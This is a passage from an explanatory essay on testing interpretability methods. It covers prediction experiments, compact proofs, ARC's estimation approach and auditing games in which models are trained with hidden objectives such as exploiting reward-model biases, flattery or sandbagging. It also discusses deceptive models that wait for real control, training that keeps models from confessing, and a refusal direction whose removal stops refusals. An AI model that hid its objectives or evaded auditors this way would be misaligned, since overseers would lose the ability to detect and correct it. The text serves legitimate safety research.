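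Some researchers use the description of a feature to predict when the feature will be active, which on its own reveals little about what the model will write. Others predict the model's output on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the ones they studied. Most prediction experiments so far have been about activations or outputs, but a more ambitious aim is to predict how further training will change a model. Developers often retrain their models, and the results can surprise them. In 2025, for example, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

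### Guessing when a feature is active

OpenAI scored each description of a GPT-2 XL neuron by the correlation between the activations that GPT-4 guessed from it, $c_i$, and the real ones, $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

The bars are averages over the $n$ tokens, and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they do not track the activations at all.

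The score depends on which texts go into it. OpenAI mixed texts on which the neuron was most active with texts chosen at random. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that this mixture biases the result. They spoiled correct descriptions and checked whether the score fell. In one test they removed half the cases a description covered, and in the other they added cases it shouldn't cover. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed both tests, including ordinary correlation but not correlation on the mixed sample.

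Their simplest example is a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If the score is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, "animal" scores as well as "pet". If it is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron, "dog" scores as well as "pet". People who judge a label by looking only at a neuron's most activating inputs in effect use the first score, so they cannot tell when a label is too broad.

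A description that perfectly predicts a neuron's activity still leaves out how the rest of the model uses that activity, as in the made-up refusal model.

### Will the answer be right?

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks. They changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency or the language of the names.

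Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm the model is known to use. In the Mary and John example, the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then outputs that name. The researchers find the directions in the residual stream that carry "first" or "second". They run the model on a new sentence and copy the activation along those directions into runs on ordinary sentences that the model gets right. If the model picked the first name in the new sentence, it should then pick the first name in each of the ordinary ones. When this works reliably, the model is probably still using its usual algorithm, so the method predicts a correct answer on the new sentence.

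Huang and colleagues compared this with an output-only baseline, the probability the model gave to its own answer. They also trained probes to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt, without checking whether the model used those activations. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

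| Task | Model's confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a price within a range? | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The same, with the currency changed | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| The same, with names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a distracting passage | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

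The probe was the best of the three methods on ordinary price questions. When the currency was changed, the probe became almost useless, although the model still got 91% of the questions right. Counterfactual simulation got worse by much less, and it was the best method on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that knowing what a model uses to answer can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

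This kind of prediction is still limited. The method has to run the model on each new prompt, so it can flag an answer as probably wrong but cannot identify in advance which prompts will cause errors. It also doesn't predict what the wrong answer will be. It requires a known algorithm, and its advantage was small on the exam questions, which have little in common except their multiple-choice format. When the researchers lengthened the prompts in an instruction-following task, the model's confidence was a better predictor than the method, scoring 0.93 against 0.86.

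### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made their predictions without running the models on the new inputs. They trained 270 tiny transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules give different answers on strings such as "))((", but the training data contained no such strings.

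The researchers then looked at the models' attention on ordinary strings. In some models, a head consistently separated the positions where the string had already broken the nesting rule from those where it had not. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the new, badly nested strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

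Li and colleagues also tested a simple baseline that predicted the rule from only a model's depth, its number of heads and one training setting. On models held out at random, the baseline scored 0.95 on the same scale as above, compared with 0.85 for the heads. But when they held out every model with a particular combination of depth and training setting, the baseline fell to 0.54, barely better than chance, while the heads still scored 0.73. Looking inside the models was therefore most useful when there were no similar models to learn from. Even then, a few attention statistics that nobody had interpreted scored slightly higher than the heads, at 0.75.

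One type of these heads made models worse at applying the rule that the heads predicted. When the researchers forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, models with that type rejected more of the badly nested strings.

This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that the best predictors were features the model used. But they were judging individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues were comparing many models. Across many models, a side effect of learning a rule can predict behaviour as well as the mechanism does. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a frontier model in which to look for such correlations.

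The bracket models are also a reason to distrust circuit tests on ordinary data. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on the new strings, and the two effects were only weakly related. Eighteen of the smallest models classified the new strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on the ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. These models have at most about 150,000 parameters. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting failures to generalise in current models a significant challenge.

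### Do explanations help people predict?

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations improve people's predictions. Their participants guessed the outputs of simple classifiers for text and tables of data, before and after studying explanations of them. Of the five explanation methods they tried, one clearly helped with tables and another clearly helped people predict the output after a slight change to the input. They found little clear evidence of any other benefit. How highly people rated an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

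Most of these methods identified influential words or columns but did not describe the computation inside the model, so the result may not hold for circuits. It is still a reason to be careful with the "satisfying insight" that Anthropic's researchers reported for a quarter of their prompts. An outsider could test that insight by using an attribution graph to predict what Haiku will do when a few words of the prompt change, and checking whether those predictions are more accurate than those of somebody who has seen only the prompt and the answer.

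### Innocent requests that a model refuses

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed a much harder test. Researchers would explain why a chat model with a few billion parameters, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, refuses some requests. They would then use the explanation to write requests that look completely innocent but that the model will firmly refuse.

An explanation such as "the model refuses dangerous requests" would not help, because it predicts that the model will answer innocent requests. To pass the test, researchers would have to find where the model's idea of danger differs from a person's. The test doesn't require agreement on what percentage of the model the explanation covers. The sceptics thought that strong results would probably be "the best interp results by far", but they doubted that anyone could achieve them by working up from small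 parts of a big model.

Nanda liked the idea. One approach would be to compare prompts that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" and "carrot", find the parts of the model that respond to the difference, and train an SAE on those parts. An unexpected feature that pushes the model towards refusal would then suggest what to add to an innocent request to make the model refuse it.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models largely controlled refusal. Removing that direction stopped the models refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But adding a direction means changing the model's activations directly. The challenge is to get the same effect with words alone, and to know beforehand that it will work.

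Li and colleagues point to a closer match, a 2026 study by Gurnee and others at Anthropic of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. From the attention patterns, the researchers predicted which characters would disrupt the model's count of the line's length. Inserting those characters did disrupt it, as a visual illusion disrupts a person's judgement of length. The researchers had correctly predicted strange behaviour in a commercial model, though counting characters is far simpler than deciding what to refuse.

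In October 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, went further and asked researchers to predict an AI's thoughts in advance. Taken literally, this would be too strict. Someone who wrote every line of a route planner understands the program, but still can't say which way it will send a driver across London without running it. A fairer test would be to predict the kind of thing a model will consider, for example that it will check whether it is being tested before it answers. That would still be much harder than predicting where Haiku loses count.

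### Predicting a model without understanding it

Hubinger considered basing the safety standard he proposed in 2023 on prediction. He saw the appeal, because people ultimately want to predict what a model will do in new situations, such as whether it will turn on its operators once it gets the chance. But he rejected prediction as a sufficient test, for two reasons.

The first is that people can predict a model without understanding it. Reading a lot of web text and practising is probably the best way for a person to learn to guess a language model's next token. Someone with more resources could train a similar model and see what it does. The bracket experiment is a small example of this. The baseline that scored 0.95 had learned from similar models which rule each combination of settings tends to produce. It had no information about the internals of the model being predicted.

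Researchers can partly fix this by giving an explanation credit only for what it adds to such a baseline. For frontier models, the baseline should include the developer's earlier models and smaller versions of the same model, which often behave similarly. If their behaviour predicts a refusal as well as the circuit does, the circuit should get no credit for the prediction.

Hubinger's other objection is harder to answer. Correct predictions in cases that researchers can test may give no evidence about the case that matters, which they may be unable to create. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees something that testers cannot produce. The usual example is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. More realistically, a model might wait until it really controls a company's servers, and be good at telling real control from a simulation.

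The refusal challenge mostly avoids the first objection, because surprising refusals are hard to guess from experience with other models. The second objection still applies, because finding innocent requests that trigger a refusal would show that researchers can find some unexpected triggers, but not that they have found all the important ones. To show that they had, they would need to draw a conclusion about every possible input, including ones they cannot try.

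### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

A mathematical proof can cover every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this approach with small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

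Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove this accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the model works. This would be infeasible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the model to cover many inputs at once.

In these models, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output. Because the head outputs a weighted average, the researchers could prove that mixed inputs are no worse than certain simple ones. They then needed to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A still shorter proof relies on attention depending almost entirely on a number's size,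 and treats all sufficiently small numbers together.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Free parameters left unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of what remains to be understood. It counts the numbers one would still have to observe to describe the model's behaviour fully. Across 102 proof strategies, proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter.

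Shorter proofs also guaranteed less, because wherever a proof simplifies the model, it has to assume that whatever it leaves out does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, since it replaces the unexplained parts with their worst possible values, whereas a circuit test would use an average. The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Some of the short proofs treat attention as following a single pattern based on size, and these gave better guarantees for models in which that pattern was more dominant.

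Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem when errors pass through several steps. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and each has a simple approximation with a small error. In the real model, these errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but nobody could prove this without multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is supposed to avoid. Assuming the worst at each step gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. This happened in a model with only one layer, whereas frontier models have many.

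### Counting the surprise that remains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, funded the project on compact proofs but thinks proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of π. Everyone expects a tenth of them to be zeros, because nobody has found a pattern that would make zeros more or less common. But nobody has proved it, since proving the absence of a pattern is very hard.

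ARC therefore looks for what it calls heuristic explanations. These give a best guess by treating parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the model that finds the largest of four numbers, this method gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But a heuristic estimate can be wrong and, unlike a valid proof, may need revising if the network contains a connection that nobody has noticed.

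To compare explanations, ARC counts how much surprise they leave, in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

The first term is the number of facts in the explanation that just happened to be true. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, this is like 256 coins all coming up heads, so the surprise is 256 bits. Now suppose somebody notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. This costs 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and the total falls to

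$$1 + 256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107 \text{ bits}$$

The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the last gate computes "A or not A", which is always true. Stating all the coincidences in the pattern of gates takes 23 bits, and nothing surprising remains, so the total is 23 bits.

An exact copy of the model could pass some of the earlier tests but does badly on this one, because every arbitrary detail in an explanation adds to the total. A long list of special cases is acceptable only if no shorter account exists, as may be true of facts that a model has memorised. Once the total is about as large as the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, which suggests when to stop looking. ARC could calculate all this by hand for a circuit with 15 gates, but for a language model somebody would first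 have to find the explanation and decide which of its details are arbitrary.

### Estimates that have to match random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) replaces the question of how good an explanation is with a contest. Suppose $M(x)$ is 1 if a model does something catastrophic on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and the aim is to estimate its average, $\mu$. The obvious way is to run the model on $N$ random inputs. The resulting estimate $\hat\mu$ has an expected squared error of

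$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2\big] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]}{N}$$

ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation of a model always makes it possible to predict the model's behaviour by reasoning from its structure, at least as well as sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation may be about as long as the model's list of parameters, but no longer. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

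Researchers hope to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because these networks have a lot of structure to exploit. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is $10^{-18}$, so observing the catastrophe by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs. If researchers know that the events are independent, they can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total. This partly answers Hubinger's second objection, because it gives information about an event that nobody has seen.

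As first stated, the principle has a loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. To fix this, ARC splits the input into a context and a random remainder, and requires good estimates on average over contexts that the explanation cannot anticipate. The method must also be "mechanistic". Suppose a model outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give the estimate that the model nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic method may include those hundred results in its estimate, but it needs a structural reason to extend them to other inputs. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". If it finds one, the principle could serve as a definition of mechanistic interpretability, an idea that Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* discusses.

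That definition would not require anyone to understand the model. ARC expects the explanations to be as incomprehensible to people as the networks are, so that only an algorithm could use them. ARC's approach could therefore work even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Optimism is wrong, but people would then get a number and no insight that they could check for themselves.

So far the method has beaten sampling on very small, untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, or about 330,000 parameters. The task is to estimate their average output on random inputs. The algorithm does this without running the network. It starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and uses the weights to calculate the corresponding statistics for each layer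 in turn.

ARC's algorithm beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. It did especially well on rare outputs. $N$ samples provide almost no information about an event much rarer than one in $N$. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

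Random networks are the easy case because their activations follow simple statistical patterns. Training creates specific relationships among many neurons, which an estimate of dangerous behaviour would have to capture. ARC suspects that the algorithm can track these relationships if it receives extra advice about which ones matter, updated at every step of training. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final set of weights is trained.

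Winer explains that if ARC had a method that worked on real models, developers would train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably low. Interpretability would then no longer be the independent check that Amodei wants. Training would reward any change that lowers the estimate, even if the true rate stays the same, so ARC's plan requires an estimator that stays accurate during such training. It also requires a computer-readable definition of catastrophe and a realistic description of the inputs the model will receive. If either leaves out the situation in which a model would turn on its operators, the estimate could be accurate for the cases it covers but omit that one.

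## Finding flaws that were planted on purpose

Nobody knows how often a model would turn on its operators, so nobody can check an estimate of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a flaw into a model and asking other people to find it. They call the exercise an auditing game and the flawed model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

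One group, the red team, chooses a flaw and trains the model to have it. The auditors receive the model, and sometimes its training data, without knowing what the red team did. The red team then grades the auditors' report against the flaw it planted. No other test of a large model can provide a known right answer like this. Hubinger proposed this kind of game in *Automating Auditing*, a research plan for Redwood Research. Some games require auditors only to name the unwanted behaviour, while others also require them to explain what causes it.

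### A model trained to please its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a March 2025 Anthropic paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game. Developers train assistants using scores from a reward model, which imitates human judgements. The reward model makes mistakes, so an assistant could learn to chase high scores rather than give good answers. The red team set out to plant this flaw in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

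The red team invented 52 biases for reward models. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is out of place, and lower scores to answers that suggest seeing a doctor. The team generated fake news stories, paper abstracts, memos and chat logs describing these biases, and trained the model on them. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, leaving out the other five. Further training made it less likely to reveal any of this when questioned.

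The game needed a model with a general objective, not just 47 separate habits. The red team therefore tested the model on the five biases it had never practised exploiting, and found that it now exploited those more often too. They also gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias. When that bias was a liking for blocks of computer code, the model put part of its answer to a question about a different article, on solar panels, in a needless code block. Articles about the biases of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect, so the model had not simply become suggestible.

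### Four teams

The auditors had about a day to look for anything concerning. The red team then pointed out the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To pass, an auditing team had to attribute this habit to the model exploiting reward-model biases and list more than 90% of the 52 biases.

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. One sample contained 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of which (0.01%) came from the fake documents. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies.

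| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights and data | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | SAE features and prefilling | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs allowed | Prefilling, then searching the data | 10 |
| 4 | Text in and out only | Never found it | More than 70 |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. It sometimes elicited information that the model would not give when asked directly.

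Three teams succeeded by finding the fake documents, which made the biases easy to list. The fourth team named fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause.

Auditors don't always need to see inside a model. Team 3 had the weights but succeeded without using them. It also had the training data, which team 4 lacked. Marks and colleagues think that, without the data, team 4 had too many hypotheses to consider. For example, it could not rule out that somebody had trained the model directly to have each odd habit. The members of team 4 also came from outside Anthropic, so the two teams may have differed in other ways.

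Team 1's 90 minutes was the time of the fastest person in a larger group, so a typical auditor with an SAE might take much longer. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member in New York found the documents before most of the Californian members were awake. The organisers then split the team in two, with that person in team 1.

### What the SAEs contributed

That researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features became active. After inspecting almost 200 of them, the researcher found one for reward-model biases. The fake documents were among the training texts that activated this feature most strongly.

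At first, Marks and colleagues thought the SAE had uncovered hidden knowledge in the model. Then they tried a simpler method, using the same sentence to search the training data with a small, openly available model that ranks texts by similarity of meaning. A fake document ranked 20th. This search did not use the model under investigation, so it could not have revealed that model's hidden knowledge. The SAE, too, might only have matched one text about AI behaviour with another.

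SAEs did better in further tests. The similarity search usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the assistant puts chocolate in a recipe. SAE features often still led to the documents, even though a recipe and an article about reward models have little in common on the surface. Two reward-model features were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, whatever the conversation was about. The model had apparently linked the biases to its representation of the assistant. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and they thought to look at the marker only after noticing such a feature there.

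Marks and colleagues had less clear evidence about causes. Strengthening or weakening the reward-model features greatly changed the biased behaviour, but for some biases the change was in the wrong direction, and they could not explain why. They conclude that interpretability can in principle help with audits, and that they would need more blind games to know whether it does in practice.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Two black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, had revealed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but both almost always failed on the new one.

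An existing SAE did better. It had not been trained on the fake documents, yet one of its 20 most active features responded both to those documents and to the model exploiting a bias, whether by quoting a country's population or recommending a film. In the original Llama, that feature had responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so its usual label would not have suggested a connection to reward models. Nobody ran a game with the new model, and the researchers do not know whether the feature would have helped an auditor who hadn't been told the answer.

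### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

One model and four teams are too few to compare methods, and people cannot repeat the test once they know the answer. AI agents can repeat it because they start each run with no memory of earlier ones. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that uncovered the hidden goal of a test model. Anthropic began using these agents to help audit its frontier models.

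Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then built a much larger version of the game, *AuditBench*, by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained in each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger form of training to discourage the model from admitting to it. Each combination produced a separate model, for a total of 56.

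The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. White-box tools, which use a model's internals, included SAEs, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted tokens) and the activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). The agent audited every model 16 times in every configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. In each audit it could make up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour.

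| Extra tool | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, continuing plain text, or writing the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many prompts: prefilling | 51.6% |
| writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| continuing plain text | 58.0% |

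The default agent scored about 37% according to the benchmark's announcement, slightly higher than in the paper. The best tools all used a second model to write a varied set of prompts, and none involved examining the target model's internals.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confessing. On these, the average success rate was 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% without one. The tools made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned their behaviour from example conversations. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than when it only chatted. The gains from black-box tools also depended on the target and largely disappeared on the hardest models, where no tool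 added more than 2.1 points.

SAEs clearly helped in one case. A model trained on documents argued against AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. Using only chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it saw active features for AI governance and for criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. This is how white-box auditing ought to work, with evidence from inside the model suggesting a new question to ask. But the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the same model with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so it is not a fully independent test.

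### When the evidence does not help

Some tools produced good evidence but did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they gave a tool's output to a judge model, which decided whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. They then compared the judge's verdicts with how often an agent using the tool succeeded.

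Part of the gap came from the agent not using the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

Agents also failed to work out what the evidence meant. When given unsolvable programming problems, one model wrote code that merely returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue for anyone who already suspects cheating on tests. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

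This last difficulty may be the most important for interpretability. Confirming a suspicion is much easier than forming the right one, and SAEs produce long lists of features without indicating which ones matter. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* reached a similar conclusion with a different game. Auditors had to identify which of two models had a hidden harmful behaviour, when both performed almost equally well on harmless data. With small image classifiers and some hints, one method always picked the right model. With language models, neither black-box nor white-box methods were effective until the auditors were given hints about the kind of behaviour involved.

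Sheshadri and colleagues think the tool-to-agent gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 was not a strong model even when they tested it. The AuditBench scores therefore partly reflect Haiku's ability, and a white-box tool that confused it might help a stronger investigator.

### Too easy or too hard

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptics raised a problem that affects every game of this kind. If the red team may only use ordinary fine-tuning to plant a flaw, the flaw could be much easier to find than one that arose naturally throughout training. But if the red team may do anything, it can train the model specifically to defeat the auditors' tools, which might then fail in the game even if they would have caught a real schemer. The sceptics could see no way to write rules that avoided both problems.

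Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws planted in AuditBench's models may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model. In the 2025 game, the fake documents stated the hidden objective outright, which a real model's training data may never do.

Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find for reasons unrelated to concealment. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two published collections of flawed models and found that the training had damaged many of them. One collection came from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which small models learn a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Its designers had trained some models to answer only "yes" or "no", which made them worse at general conversation and their reasoning unnatural.

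Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of these models with the same rules, using a gentler method that trains a model to favor one answer over another. The retrained models were closer to the original in most respects. The logit lens tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when the model had recovered more of its general abilities. In the other collection, 19 small models with harmless quirks, the logit lens also did better on models that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

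A tool can therefore fail in a game because the red team has damaged the model. These correlations come from models with one or two billion parameters, and the clearest ones involve only the logit lens, so they may not hold for SAEs or for frontier models. Still, they make it hard to tell whether a game is too easy or too hard, because one round of training can both leave obvious traces of the flaw and damage the model in ways that hide it.

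As a partial remedy, Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest mixing the flawed model's weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{flawed}}$$

The flaw is at full strength when $q = 1$ and gone when $q = 0$. A red team can look for a value in between at which the flaw still appears reliably and the model otherwise behaves normally. This makes the flawed model resemble the original, but it doesn't necessarily make the flaw resemble a natural one, because a flaw that developed throughout training might have changed the model a great deal.

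*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says nobody yet knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help as much with natural ones. The most direct test would be to audit models whose real faults are already known.

### Finding a flaw without understanding the model

Hubinger's objection, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, would hold even if planted flaws were perfectly realistic. He argued that auditing games measure how well a tool distinguishes between many different models, not how well anybody understands one particular model. If a developer's tools have found every flaw in 50 test models, the developer has a good reason to use them on the next model, but still has to say what the tools revealed about that model. Hubinger thought games could contribute to a safety standard by showing that a tool is robust.

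The results support him in a way that is awkward for interpretability. AuditBench's best auditor sent the target a lot of varied text and read the responses. It could identify a model's bias towards Anthropic's researchers without knowing how the model recognises them or how that recognition leads to praise. Finding a flaw therefore does not require a mechanistic explanation of it. The 2025 game was more demanding because teams had to identify a cause, but they could do so by describing the model's objective and what it had learned from its training data, without tracing a circuit.

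A white-box tool can also succeed without using information found only in the model's internals. *Pando* points out that if black-box questioning would reveal a behaviour anyway, a white-box tool may seem to help only because it leads the auditor to ask better questions. *Pando* tested for this using some models trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some trained to give misleading explanations, and some trained to give none. It compared each white-box method with a black-box method that had seen the same questions and answers. When the explanations were truthful, the black-box method did at least as well as every white-box method.

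The cases that matter most for interpretability are those in which a model's account of its own behavior is missing or false. AuditBench partly covers these cases, since its models rarely admit their flaws, and black-box tools still did best overall. But its models show their flaws in ordinary conversation, at least on the right topic, so a good enough set of prompts will reveal them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough in a 2025 game by Taylor and others, in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box methods seem most likely to fail when a model's outputs show nothing unusual.

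### The case for keeping score

Samuel Marks, who worked on both the 2025 game and AuditBench, still thinks games are worth working on. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), he argues that alignment research suffers from having no agreed measure of progress. People who design model architectures know they are trying to lower the loss for a given amount of training compute, but alignment researchers often cannot tell whether a project is working, so they argue about it or defer to a few prominent people. Marks proposes that auditing researchers build tools that raise an agent's success rate on a standard set of games.

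Several groups have methods for describing how two versions of a model differ, and they typically test a method by trying it on a few models and judging whether the results look sensible. Marks would give the method to an auditing agent and see whether it helps the agent discover that a model trained to write insecure code now misbehaves in other ways. Planted flaws are especially useful for such tests because the researchers know what there is to find, so they can count what an auditor misses. With a model that has no planted flaws, they can usually check only whether the problems the auditor reports are real.

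Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that the idea was a contradiction in terms. He argued that important scientific advances introduce new concepts, which nobody can score on a scale devised for the old ones. He also thought that machine learning researchers' habit of chasing metrics was a large part of why people understand the resulting models so poorly. Marks replied that people with a real insight should be able to solve a problem that nobody else can. His example was the nuclear physicists who, in 1945, produced a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

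If the aim is to catch bad models, Marks has the stronger argument, because a method that catches more of them is useful whether or not it is a scientific advance. But the success rate he proposes is a poor guide to whether a model has been understood, because it can rise without any gain in understanding. On AuditBench, the quickest way to raise it was to have a second model write more prompts, and researchers guided by the score would work on that instead of on SAEs.

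Marks acknowledges other weaknesses. When he wrote, there was only one good model for open-ended audits, the one from the 2025 game, and its unusual training had made it less coherent than a normal model. Researchers who know what the flaw is may also steer their agent towards it when they write its instructions. Marks would find it "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from planted flaws, because researchers might end up with techniques that work on nothing else. He suggests also testing agents on released models with known faults, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. These faults were not planted, but the list of known faults includes only those that users and developers happened to notice.

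### Twenty finds in twenty tries

Suppose an auditing method has found the flaw in 20 test models out of 20, and a developer now wants to use it on a new model. If the method misses a proportion $m$ of flaws, the chance of finding $n$ in a row is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

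For $n = 20$ this is 13.9%. A perfect record of 20 could belong to a method that misses about one flaw in seven.

| Different flaws found, with none missed | Miss rate that remains possible |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

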